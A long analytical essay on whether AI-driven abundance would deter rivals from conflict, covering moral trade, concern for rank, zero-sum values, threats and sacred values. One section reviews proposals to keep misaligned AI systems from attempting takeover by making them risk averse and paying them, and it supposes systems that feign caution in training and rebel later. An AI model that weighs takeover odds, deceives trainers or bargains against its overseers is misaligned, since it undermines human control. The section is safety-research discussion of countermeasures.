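Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to remove many of the obstacles to moral trade. It could enforce contracts that neither side can break and search for deals that people would otherwise miss. Such contracts would stop Paul from secretly eating meat, but Victoria would still not know what he would have done without the deal, unless an AI could also predict his behaviour very well.

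### Hybrid goods and clashes between linear values

Two groups can sometimes use the same resources to achieve both their aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the result a hybrid good. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could create a shared society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Suppose two groups with linear values each own half of all resources. If they act separately, each gets 50% of what it would get from owning everything. If they pool their resources to produce a hybrid that each group values 80% as much as its favourite use, both get 80%. Pooling is better for both whenever each values the hybrid more than half as much as its favourite. With ten equal groups, each would have to value the hybrid only a little more than a tenth as much as its favourite, although it would be much harder to find something that served all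 ten.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect few such hybrids when both groups have linear values and care about the distant future as much as the present. Each group would look for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources, and would probably settle on something very specific. A computer designed to produce the most bliss per watt would probably produce little wisdom, and a design for both might do less than half as well at each. The groups would then do better to keep their resources separate.

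Groups may gain less from trading with each other when their values are similar than when they are very different. Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect Annie to gain more from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both believers. By the same reasoning, two utilitarian movements that disagreed about which experiences are best might gain more from trading with a traditional religion than with each other. The two movements could still divide the galaxies between them, but their only reason to keep to the division would be to avoid the damage from fighting.

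Satiable values are much easier to accommodate. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a small fraction of all resources could produce a nearly ideal future by the standards of many satiable moral views, and they recommend setting that fraction aside.

### How wealth changes what people want

People often have both satiable and linear wants, as in the earlier example of comforts and monuments, and the linear ones can take up most of their spending as they get richer. Someone who seems to want only a comfortable life when earning $100,000 a year might spend most of their income on a cause if they earned $100 million a year.

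Moorhouse and MacAskill expect abundance to shift spending towards whichever wants saturate most slowly, but they deny that those wants have to be altruistic. Although people's interest in their own comfort usually fades faster than their interest in helping others, someone might still consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want as many happy copies of themselves as possible, collect galaxies, or build ever more shrines to their own image. Others might spend everything on an ideology they had never examined.

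Even altruism would not make rivals safer, because altruistic goals can also be unlimited. A ruler who wants to fill galaxies with happy people has as much use for the last galaxy as one who wants them all for his own glory. Leaders cannot tell from a rival's present behaviour whether it will be content with a share once it is rich. This is a serious problem for Drexler's argument, and it adds to the case for bargaining early.

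Moorhouse and MacAskill also roughly guess that if one person in 100 had altruistic values, such people might make up about one in ten of those with approximately linear values. The rest would want the same resources for other purposes.

#### What billionaires do with their money

Moorhouse and MacAskill support their doubts about altruism with figures on today's billionaires, whose total wealth they put at around $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, that wealth produces $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of the return. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that wealth is hardly correlated with the proportion people give, and that within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

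They treat the figure as weak evidence, with good reason. It compares gifts with an assumed return, much of which billionaires may neither spend nor give away. If they spent another $50 billion a year on themselves, half of their spending would go to philanthropy. A founder who leaves her shares to a foundation when she dies seems ungenerous until then. The figure also varies with the group. Bostrom and colleagues put the rate for the ten richest Americans at about 10%.

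The figure is still evidence against the idea that wealth reliably makes people altruistic. Billionaires can already buy almost every comfort on sale, so if altruism usually came next, we would expect them to give much more. But the figure is weak evidence about whether their remaining wants are linear. People who reinvest most of their returns may always want more wealth, or they may want to keep control of a company or have no better idea what to do with the money.

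A 6% share could also be enough to satisfy values that cost little. If owners of capital received nearly all the income in a world 75 times richer than in 2017, 6% of their income would come to more than $40,000 a year for everyone. But the owners would have to give it to people in general, and many of today's large gifts go to universities and museums.

### Making AI systems easy to satisfy

Developers have some influence over the values of the AI systems they train, whereas a government cannot choose its rivals' values. If AI systems become parties to the bargain, developers could try to train them to be satisfied with small shares. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to be risk averse about resources such as money and computing power, and suggests that risk aversion of this kind is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world.

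Suppose training leaves a system with the unintended goal of making paperclips, and it expects its developers to shut it down if they find out. It has little to lose by trying to take over. If the developers paid it for its work and let it spend the money on paperclips, subject to safety checks, it would lose that income if a takeover attempt failed.

The paper's example uses the utility function 1 − e^(−αw) discussed earlier, with wealth w in dollars and α = 0.01. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay. It would then prefer a promise of about $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. Paid as a steady income, that is about ten cents a day for each running copy.

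More generally, let p be the chance of a successful rebellion and q the chance that people pay as promised. If a failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves the system with nothing, and victory brings it close to its maximum utility of 1, it is indifferent between rebelling and cooperating when q(1 − e^(−αx)) = p. The smallest payment that can keep it loyal is therefore

x = −ln(1 − p/q) / α

This has a solution only when q, the system's confidence that it will be paid, is greater than p, its chance of a successful rebellion. With α = 0.01 and an even chance of success, raising that confidence from 51% to 90% lowers the required payment to about $81. If the system became 95% sure of winning while still only 90% confident of being paid, no payment would be enough. The proposal therefore works best for systems that are capable but still unsure of victory. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying those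 systems to reveal any unintended goals and to help make their more powerful successors safe.

Developers could succeed with a range of risk aversion levels. A system with an α 10,000 times smaller would be almost neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but paying it about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, would still keep it from rebelling under the original assumptions. An extremely risk-averse system, however, would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for what it believed was a 50% chance of receiving $394.

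#### Evidence from current models

Developers seem able to make models more risk averse. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, Betley and colleagues needed only 32 training examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk averse. In early experiments by Zhang and colleagues, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes.

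*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training, which teaches a model traits described in a written constitution, also made models more risk averse in situations unlike those in their training. The amount of training text mattered far more than any other feature of the method. The models were fairly small (9 to 31 billion parameters), and the study leaves open whether their preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation.

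Some leading models are already mildly risk averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured their risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk neutral at all stakes.

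These models become more cautious as the stakes rise, as the proposal requires, but they are not nearly cautious enough. A system that valued an even chance of owning the universe at 15% below its expected value would still trade it only for a guaranteed share of more than 42%. By contrast, the system with α = 0.01 would trade an even chance of $10 million for a guaranteed $70 or so. No one knows whether the models' caution would keep growing at higher stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* suggests that they may have learned it from human writing or from later safety training, but does not establish which.

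#### Objections to the proposal

Developers cannot safely offer a system a real chance to take over the world to see whether it refuses. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but concedes that a huge gap would remain between those prizes and world takeover. A system that already wanted vast resources might also act cautiously during training and rebel later.

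The paper argues that it is easier to teach a system caution than to give it good goals. A trainer can calculate which of two gambles a cautious system should choose, but would struggle to check whether a system that wrote a million lines of code had followed its instructions. Caution also protects people from many different goals, whether the system is trying to make paperclips or staples. These are good reasons to expect caution to be easier to train, but they do not guarantee that it will last in systems much more capable than their trainers.

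A sophisticated system might also abandon such odd preferences on reflection, since most people would think it foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. But the preferences are consistent, so nobody could use a series of bets to guarantee that the system loses, and the system would have no obvious reason to change them.

Risk aversion could sometimes give a system a motive to seize control. A system whose only goal was human welfare and that was strongly averse to the worst outcomes might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent an even worse fate. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this danger and advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

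The paper argues that payment would help in milder cases, because the system could use its money to soften a catastrophe. If it were 90% sure it could do this, it would follow instructions that made a catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would need to be more than 99.9% sure to follow instructions that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold. Such a system could be a poor adviser to leaders trying to end an arms race, since almost any serious proposal would carry some risk of making matters worse.

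The system also has to believe that people will pay. Developers control almost everything it sees and may make fake offers in tests, so it has reason to be suspicious. Small payments make this suspicion easier to overcome, because developers can afford to build a long record of keeping their promises.

If AI systems are conscious, ten cents a day may be enough to keep them peaceful but still be deeply unfair. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly for this reason and partly in case developers misjudge how cautious the systems are. But a system trained to settle for very little might never ask for more, so people would have to work out what they owed it without relying on its demands.

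## Rank, status and power over others

If two neighbours both become a thousand times richer, neither has overtaken the other. A party that wants to be ahead of its rival therefore gains less from abundance than a party that cares only about its own holdings, and it has more reason to try to seize control.

### Why growth cannot give everyone a high rank

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch divided the economy into two parts. One part, which includes farms and factories, can keep producing more from each hour of work, so its products can eventually reach everyone. The other consists of goods that are scarce for physical or social reasons, or that get worse as more people use them. Hirsch called these *positional goods*, and his examples include Old Master paintings, leisure land, senior jobs and little-known tourist destinations.

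Hirsch never defined "positional good" exactly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term. Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. A private beach is positional in Hirsch's sense even if its owner never compares it with other beaches. A suit for a job interview is positional only in Frank's sense. Tailors can make as many suits as people want, but a suit helps a candidate only if it is smarter than the other candidates' suits. The top places in any ranking are positional in both senses.

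Advanced AI might relieve some shortages of the first kind. Engineers could restore forests or build new coastline, and Tyssedal notes that some of Hirsch's limits are temporary. But nobody can make another original Rembrandt or a second Jerusalem. And in a town of 1,000 households, only 100 can be among the richest 100, however much they all earn. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* similarly notes that even with higher productivity, not everyone can be president of the company.

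Fixed supply also gives people a reason to care about relative wealth even if they have no interest in status. If 1,000 families want the 100 houses overlooking a bay, the richest families get them. When everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the price rises and the same families still get the houses.

Hirsch drew almost the opposite conclusion from Drexler's. He thought that once growth had satisfied people's basic needs, they would turn to positional goods, and conflict over distribution would return. He also expected the competition to be wasteful, as when job candidates spend more years in education to compete for the same number of senior posts. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, describes a similar "arms race" in spending. If people care more about how their houses compare with other people's than about how their holidays do, they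 may all work longer to buy bigger houses and end up with the same rank and less free time.

*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), an essay on the book, argues that Hirsch's definition is far too broad and that people could learn to live with a shortage of holiday homes in the Hamptons. They probably could, but whether rival powers could accept second place depends on how much they care about being first.

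### Rank in the two-party model

A simple way to add rank to Drexler's model is to give each party the utility

u = ln(own) + β ln(own / rival's)

where β is the weight it gives to rank. Suppose you and your neighbour each earn $64,000. With β = 1, you would accept a cut to $32,000 if it meant your neighbour earned only $16,000. With β = 5, you would accept a cut to $2,000 if your neighbour got $1,000.

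After a thousandfold expansion, an equal share is worth 6.91 whatever β is, because the parties still have equal amounts. Taking 90% is worth 7.50 + 2.20β, because the winner has nine times as much as the loser. If failure returns both to where they started, the break-even probability is therefore 6.91 / (7.50 + 2.20β).

| β | Failure returns both to the start, 1.5-fold growth | Failure returns both to the start, 1,000-fold growth | Loser gets 10%, any growth |
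|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Abundance still restrains parties that care about rank if a fight would destroy the gains. With β = 1, the break-even probability rises from 0.13 to 0.71. But two evenly matched rivals facing a thousandfold expansion would both prefer to fight if β were above about 2.9. With β = 5, a millionfold expansion would raise the break-even probability only to 0.54.

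If the loser gets 10% of an intact expansion, growth makes no difference. As β rises, the break-even probability approaches 0.50, its value in a zero-sum contest.

Concern for rank also narrows the range of acceptable deals. Without it, a party with even odds of winning would accept about 2% of a thousandfold expansion rather than risk destroying it. With β = 1 it would require 22%, and with β = 5 it would require 61%, a share that two parties cannot both have. A party offered 10% would be 200 times richer than today, but if its β were above 2.4 it would prefer today's equality, so the deal would not be a Pareto improvement.

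### How much people care about rank

Economists have tried to measure this concern by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. In *Is more always better*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earn $25,000, or $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. According to Harvard Magazine, they surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, and 48% chose the lower income with the higher rank. In the model above, anyone who chooses this way must have a β of at least 0.5.

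Some of those people may have wanted a smaller gap between themselves and others, rather than to come first. *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021) therefore added a third option in which everyone earned the same. Among 1,119 Americans, 43% still chose to be ahead, 25% chose equality and 32% chose the highest income. As before, choosing to be ahead implies a β of about 0.5 or more. The share choosing rank varied by subject. It was 55% for university entrance test scores, but only about 25% for house size or paid holiday.

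Germans seem less concerned with rank. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people to choose between €3,000 a month when others get €2,000 and €4,000 when others get €6,000. Only 33% chose the first, although that choice requires a β of just 0.35. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose it, which suggests the question does measure concern for rank. This concern also appears outside the West. Carlsson and Qin, who surveyed households in rural China, cite earlier work that found very little difference between Chinese and American students.

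The surveys suggest that ordinary people's β is often below 1, which would leave most of the restraint Drexler describes in place. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) found that about 45% of the benefit of a higher income came from its effect on relative income. That corresponds to a β of about 0.8 and a break-even probability of 0.74 after thousandfold growth. But the surveys provide little evidence about the minority most concerned with rank, and people who compete to lead a country may well belong to it.

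People may also care more about rank as they get richer. When Solnick and Hemenway later asked about two levels of income, 33% chose rank at the lower level and 48% when all the incomes were four times as high. Mageli also multiplied incomes by four and found a smaller increase, from 40% to 45%. But higher figures made no clear difference for housing, and they made people less likely to choose rank for test scores. Behringer and colleagues suspect that some people choose the higher income because they are short of money. If so, abundance would remove one of their reasons for ignoring rank. Nobody knows whether people's responses to a fourfold increase in an imaginary salary predict how they would respond to a thousandfold increase in real wealth.

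Hypothetical choices have no consequences for the people making them. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals* argues that people's actual choices show that they want real income rather than relative income. For example, many people leave a poor country where they were comfortably off for a rich one where they start near the bottom. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, found evidence that relative income does matter, though this also came from hypothetical choices. When students chose between higher pay and shorter hours, the share who chose higher pay rose from 36% to 47% if their choice affected how their income compared with others'.

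#### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald tested the concern for rank with real money. The 116 participants, mostly students, took part in groups of four. They first won or lost money by betting. Two players in each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. Before the last stage, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

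Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of 2p to 25p per pound. The players were anonymous, made the decision only once and could not keep any of the money they destroyed. Even so, 62.5% paid to destroy some, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The researchers had expected that no one would pay 25p per pound, but some players did.

Players usually destroyed the most money from whoever was richest. Those without the extra money particularly targeted the undeserved gifts. The favoured players behaved differently, and Zizzo and Oswald think many of them destroyed others' money because they expected to lose their own. Zizzo's later experiment, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, largely removed that motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decision. Almost half the players still destroyed money, but only about 23% of the others' earnings. Retaliation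 may therefore explain much of the destruction in the first experiment, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

These results suggest that Drexler may be too confident that a party will accept a small share because it is much better off than before. Some people would pay to make a richer rival poorer, even if they gained nothing else. But the players were destroying only a few pounds that a researcher had just handed out. A government that tried to destroy a rival's wealth would risk its own cities, and it would have to spend far more than 25p for each pound it destroyed.

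### Does national growth make people happier?

Surveys of happiness offer another way to estimate β. A person whose pay rises while everyone else's stays the same gains both income and rank, but a person whose income rises along with everyone else's gains only income. If happiness followed the model, income differences within a country would affect it 1 + β times as strongly as national growth. With β = 5, growth would bring people only a sixth of the happiness they would get if they alone received the same rise.

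The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that economic growth might do almost nothing to make people happier. He found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness in surveys from 1946 to 1970 showed no lasting rise even though incomes had grown. Both findings would make sense if people cared only about their rank. Abundance would then do nothing to restrain rivals, since a given share would be worth the same to them whatever the total.

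Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with much more data, including a Gallup poll covering more than 130 countries. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives. Doubling income went with an increase in satisfaction of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, both between countries and between people within one country, which would put β close to zero. They also found that changes in survey questions had hidden a rise in satisfaction in Japan, which had been a main example of growth without happiness. They agreed that the United States had become richer since the 1970s without becoming happier.

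Easterlin continued to defend his view. In a 2020 paper, he and Kelsey O'Connor argued that happiness and income rise and fall together during booms and recessions, so studies of short periods find a link that disappears over longer ones. Matthew Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from about 33,000 employed Americans and found in 2021 that happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, well beyond the $75,000 at which earlier researchers had thought it levelled off. This supports Drexler's use of a logarithm, but studies of individuals cannot settle whether Easterlin is right, because people with higher incomes also have higher ranks.

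Two studies that tried to separate income from rank found that rank matters to wellbeing in the United States. Dynan and Ravina, in *Increasing Income Inequality, External Habits, and Self-Reported Happiness*, found that people were happier when their group was doing well compared with the local average, even after allowing for their own income. The effect was much stronger among groups with above-average incomes. The sociologist Art Alderson used survey data on whom people compare themselves with, and concluded that the effect of income on wellbeing was largely relative.

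The evidence therefore does not give a reliable value for β. The comparison between countries suggests that rank is not all that matters, but the American results suggest that it matters to some extent. Where growth fails to make people happier, they may have become used to being rich, which could happen even if nobody cared about rank. A government may also compete for first place even if winning does not make its citizens happier.

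### Can everyone become rich without losing rank?

Drexler answers that everyone can become rich while keeping their present rank. In his 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires staying on top and building starships while the global poor stayed at the bottom with "only" orbital spacecraft. The model supports this: if everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold, the ratios between their fortunes stay the same, and each party gains 6.91 whatever its β.

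His answer depends on people comparing ratios. As Mageli notes, economists also use models in which people compare differences. If one party has nine times as much as the other, a thousandfold expansion leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the gap a thousand times as large. Suppose each party's utility is its own holdings minus a third of its rival's, roughly the weight that would leave people undecided in Mageli's survey. A party with less than a quarter of the total would become worse off as the total grew. The surveys cannot show which model is right, because both can explain the same choices.

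Rivals could also agree to keep their existing ranks. Suppose a stronger party has 70% of current resources, a weaker one has 30%, and total resources could grow a thousandfold. If they fought, the stronger party would have a 70% chance of winning 90% of the expanded resources, and the weaker one would have a 30% chance. A failed attack would leave both with what they have now. If β, the weight each party puts on its resources relative to its rival's, is 1, the stronger party would need an 81% chance of winning to prefer fighting and the weaker one would need a 63% chance, so both would keep the agreement. If β is 5, the stronger party would need only a 50% chance, so it would attack.

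Such an agreement would be harder to reach with a rising power. A country whose economy grows by 5% a year while its rival's grows by 2% doubles its relative size in about 24 years. By agreeing, it would give up its chance to overtake its rival, which is why the rival would want the agreement. A permanent agreement would also lock in a hierarchy that later generations might consider unjust.

The parties would probably disagree about whether the existing ranks were fair. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000), Zizzo reports that players who had randomly received less targeted money that others had received at random. Players who had received more were at least as aggressive towards money that others had won by betting. A state that became rich by colonising others, or by having the right minerals, might likewise see nothing wrong with its lead, while its poorer neighbours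 thought it deeply unfair.

Governments could use taxes to reduce wasteful competition for rank within a country. In *Are Positional Externalities Different*, Frank suggests a remedy modelled on pollution charges, so that people who spend more to get ahead pay for the harm they do to others. No government can tax a rival power's space programme or navy, so states would have to agree on limits for themselves.

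#### More hierarchies

People can also find more ways to be near the top. A mediocre lawyer may be the best chess player in her town, and her neighbour may be admired for his roses. Abundance would give people more time for these pursuits. If they formed many small groups and compared themselves mostly with other members, far more people could hold a high rank. Dynan and Ravina's finding that people compare themselves with others in their area suggests that this could work, since a distant billionaire's starship might bother them less than a neighbour's larger house.

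High rank in one hierarchy makes up less for low rank in another when people outside the group can see that the second matters more. A chess champion may still envy the senior partner at her firm, who can afford a house on the bay. Religious movements can avoid some of this by using different standards. A monastery that measures itself by devotion does not fall behind when a bank gets richer. Great powers have less choice of standards because they watch the same few measures of each other's wealth, technology and military strength. A country that falls behind in AI will not usually feel that leading the world in football makes up for it.

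### Why power over others is harder to share

Drexler expects abundance to help less with the desire for power over others than with differences in wealth. In the talk, he says that preserving people's relative status while also reducing oppression is harder.

Power over others differs from wealth in what the other party has to give up. One person can have nine times as much money as another without the poorer person lacking anything, but nobody can command people who are free to refuse. Economic growth cannot change this, because two people cannot each have the final say over the other.

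Growth may even reduce the power that money can buy. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod gave mansions and private parks as examples of wealth that most people could never have, because they need so many servants. Rich people can hire servants today because other people need the wages. If everyone were 200 times richer, few would take the job. Robots could cook and clean just as well, but they would not satisfy an employer who enjoyed being obeyed by other people. That employer could lose from abundance, and might try to keep other people poor or force them to serve.

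The two-party model would be misleading for someone who wants to dominate others, because an equal share in that model includes no power over the rival. Drexler's "almost everyone" allows for a few such people, but they would be dangerous if they were already presidents or generals.

Fear of such people also affects everyone else. In the talk, Drexler says people object to others having great wealth and security because "those tend to be used at our expense". A community that does not care about rank may still want to be as rich as its neighbour if it thinks the neighbour might otherwise take control of it. The defences he proposes would make domination harder but would not reduce anyone's desire for it. Abundance could help pay for these defences, but also for better weapons.

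### Do states want rank for itself or for safety?

Governments may seek a high rank because they enjoy it or because they fear what a stronger state could do to them. The two motives can lead to the same behaviour but call for different solutions. If a state wants to be ahead only for safety, its β reflects how vulnerable it is, and reliable defences would lower it. If it wants prestige, its β would stay high even if nobody could attack it.

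Scholars of international relations disagree about whether security or status matters more to states. John Mearsheimer argues that great powers pursue military advantage mainly to survive, because no one can protect them or guarantee their rivals' intentions. Jonathan Renshon has found that states are more likely to start conflicts when they have less international status than they think they deserve. But a state that others do not respect may also be less safe, so his finding does not completely separate the two motives.

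Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb shows how hard it is to separate the desire for status from the desire for security. When ministers discussed the cost in 1946, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said he wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it and did not want any successor to be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. But Britain also feared the Soviet Union and could not be sure that the United States would defend it, so ministers had reasons other than prestige to build the bomb.

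Canada gives some support to the view that safety matters more than rank. It has lived for generations beside a far stronger country without trying to match its armed forces, presumably because for most of that time it did not expect an invasion. But Canada never held first place, so it had no lead to protect. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were competing for first place, spent enormous sums racing to put people on the Moon. The landing itself made neither country safer, although rockets and the reputation for building them had military value.

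Surveys of individuals give mixed evidence. In the blog post *Mea Culpa*, Robin Hanson quotes a 2005 report by Solnick and Hemenway, which found that health and safety were among the things for which people cared least about rank. People were apparently content to be safe without being safer than others. But the report also found that people chose rank more often for public goods than for private ones. Some citizens may therefore care more about their country being ahead than about being ahead themselves, so a leader who accepted second place for the country in return for great wealth and good defences could still lose their support.

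## Values about what other people do

Step 5 of the argument assumes that each party can pursue its values within its own share, but some parties cannot. A movement that wanted to end the killing of animals would still object to slaughterhouses in its neighbour's half of the galaxy, however large its own half was. A church may want everyone to share its faith, and a nation may want one particular hill.

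Some of these aims are still compatible. The neighbour might be just as happy with meat grown in vats, which would let both sides have what they want. A value is *zero-sum* if one party can satisfy it only to the extent that another party's value is frustrated. Two churches that each want every living person as a member have zero-sum values. If each instead wants as many members as possible, a growing population could give both more.

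### The liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that letting people decide their own private matters can conflict with the Pareto standard. He asked for a way of ranking outcomes that meets three conditions:

- It works whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks that outcome higher.
- At least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides the ranking.

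Sen showed that any method that meets all three will sometimes rank the options in a circle. His example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prudish man would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man decides about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. The ranking is circular. Nobody reading ranks above the prude reading because that is the prude's private choice, the prude reading ranks above the other man reading because both men prefer it, and the other man reading ranks above nobody reading because that is the other man's private choice.

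Rival states could be in the same position. Suppose a religious state and a secular one promise not to interfere with each other's laws. If each cares enough about how the other's citizens live, both might prefer a treaty requiring each to change some of its own laws. Drexler wants outcomes that almost everyone strongly prefers, and non-interference may not produce them.

The two men could sign a contract in which the prude reads the book and the other man does not. Sen objected that someone would have to check that the prude was really reading it, which would seriously intrude on private life. A treaty about how citizens worship or bring up their children would need similar inspections.

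The clash arises in this example only because the prude minds the other man's reading more than his own. If he minded his own more, the two men would not both prefer the swap. People with mild opinions about what their neighbours do can therefore leave each other alone without missing an outcome they would all prefer.

### When growth makes a party worse off

In the two-party model, A and B each start with 0.5 units. Suppose B spends its resources on something A condemns, such as factory farms, and A's utility is

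u = ln(own) − 0.02 × B's resources

After a thousandfold expansion shared equally, each has 500 units. A gains 6.9 in utility from its own wealth but loses 10.0 because B can spend so much more on the farms. The net loss of 3.1 leaves A worse off than at the start, although it is a thousand times richer.

| Growth of the total | A's gain from its own wealth | A's loss from B's spending | Net change for A |
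|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 0.1 | +2.2 |
| 100-fold | 4.6 | 1.0 | +3.6 |
| 650-fold | 6.5 | 6.5 | About 0 |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 10.0 | −3.1 |

A gains from moderate growth but loses from very large growth, because extra wealth matters less to A as it gets richer, while each extra farm B builds bothers it as much as the last. That is realistic for someone who thinks twice as many caged hens are twice as bad. Someone who objects to the practice existing at all may mind one farm as much as a thousand, so growth would not strengthen their objection. If each extra farm also mattered less to A, so that it lost 0.5 × ln(B's resources), thousandfold growth would leave it 3.5 better off.

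If A's objection does not fade, the fear of destroying the expansion no longer restrains A. If a failed attempt to seize control returned both parties to the start, A would prefer failure to sharing, so it would attack even if certain to lose. If the loser instead got 10% of an intact expansion, the probability of winning at which A would break even by attacking would fall from 0.73 after 1.5-fold growth to 0.53 after thousandfold growth.

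#### A deal to limit the practice

Suppose B promises to spend no more than 50 units on the farms, which is still a hundred times what it spends on them today. A is then 5.9 better off than today. B has to find another use for its remaining 450 units. If each of those is worth half as much to B as a unit spent on the farms, B gains 6.3 over today instead of 6.9. Both are then far better off than they are today.

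B would still prefer no limit, so A may have to compensate B for accepting one. Full compensation would take 450 of A's 500 units. A would still be 3.6 better off than today, whereas it would be 3.1 worse off if B spent freely.

Good substitutes would reduce the compensation B wants for giving up its farms. If B came to like vat-grown meat almost as much as farmed meat, it would give them up for very little, and AI might help develop such products. But a community that sacrifices animals because it believes its god commands it will not accept a substitute. If A wants the practice to occur nowhere, it will still object if even one temple continues it.

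### Threats and extortion

A's willingness to pay also gives B a reason to demand more. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or refuses. In a moral trade, both sides think the exchange has made things better.

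Abundance makes this kind of threat more powerful. Suppose B has no interest in factory farms but knows that A hates them, and threatens to spend a tenth of its resources on them. Before the expansion, this would lower A's utility by only 0.001. After thousandfold growth, a tenth of B's share is 50 units, and spending it on factory farms would lower A's utility by 1.0. A would give up as many as 316 of its 500 units to prevent that. At either scale, B would lose about 0.11 of utility by carrying out the threat.

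A has to believe that B would waste the 50 units. The unbreakable contracts that would help honest traders might also let a party commit itself to carrying out a threat.

Even a few executed threats could outweigh everything the parties gained from trade, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill. On some moral views, bad things count for more than good ones. On others, the amount of good has an upper limit but the amount of bad does not, so once the good is near its limit, further trade cannot make up for more suffering. Misery may also take fewer resources to produce than happiness. If a unit of resources could do 100 times as much harm as good, then using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would do slightly more harm than the other 99%, spent well, would do good.

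Threats would do much less damage on a view that adds good and bad together, puts an upper limit on value and does not give bad things much extra weight. But people with scruples could lose heavily even if nobody ever carried out a threat, because they would keep making concessions to rivals willing to make threats.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth. They note that little public writing exists on the topic, partly because people worry that discussing threats makes them more likely. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires sacrifices, but think rivals might not agree on a stable legal system that would do so.

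Extortion can be hard to tell from trade in any such system. A vegetarian who pays a farmer to close his farm is trading, but if someone builds a farm in order to be paid to close it, that is extortion, even though the two farms look the same. Negotiators could agree to pay only for limits on practices that existed before the talks began. This would remove the incentive to start offensive practices in order to be paid to stop, though it would reward the parties whose existing practices were the most offensive to others.

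Tobias Baumann proposed another defence in 2018, for AI systems. Designers would give a system an extra "surrogate goal", such as preventing the construction of some meaningless object. Anyone who wanted to threaten the system could then threaten to build the object, and nobody would suffer if they did. This would work only if the system gave as much weight to preventing the object as to preventing real harm, and the threatener believed that it did.

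### Offering money for sacred values

Psychologists use the term *sacred values* for commitments that people refuse to trade for material benefits. Some experiments suggest that offering payment for such a commitment makes people angrier, so a government that uses new wealth to try to settle a moral conflict might make it worse.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed settlers, students and refugees living in the West Bank and Gaza. About half of the students supported Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the concessions in question. The researchers classed people as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any trade-off on the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This described 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

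Each person then considered a hypothetical peace deal. A random third saw only the basic deal, a third saw it with a material benefit added, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers designed two deals for each group, and the table shows one per group.

| Group | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 Israeli settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
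| 535 Palestinian refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
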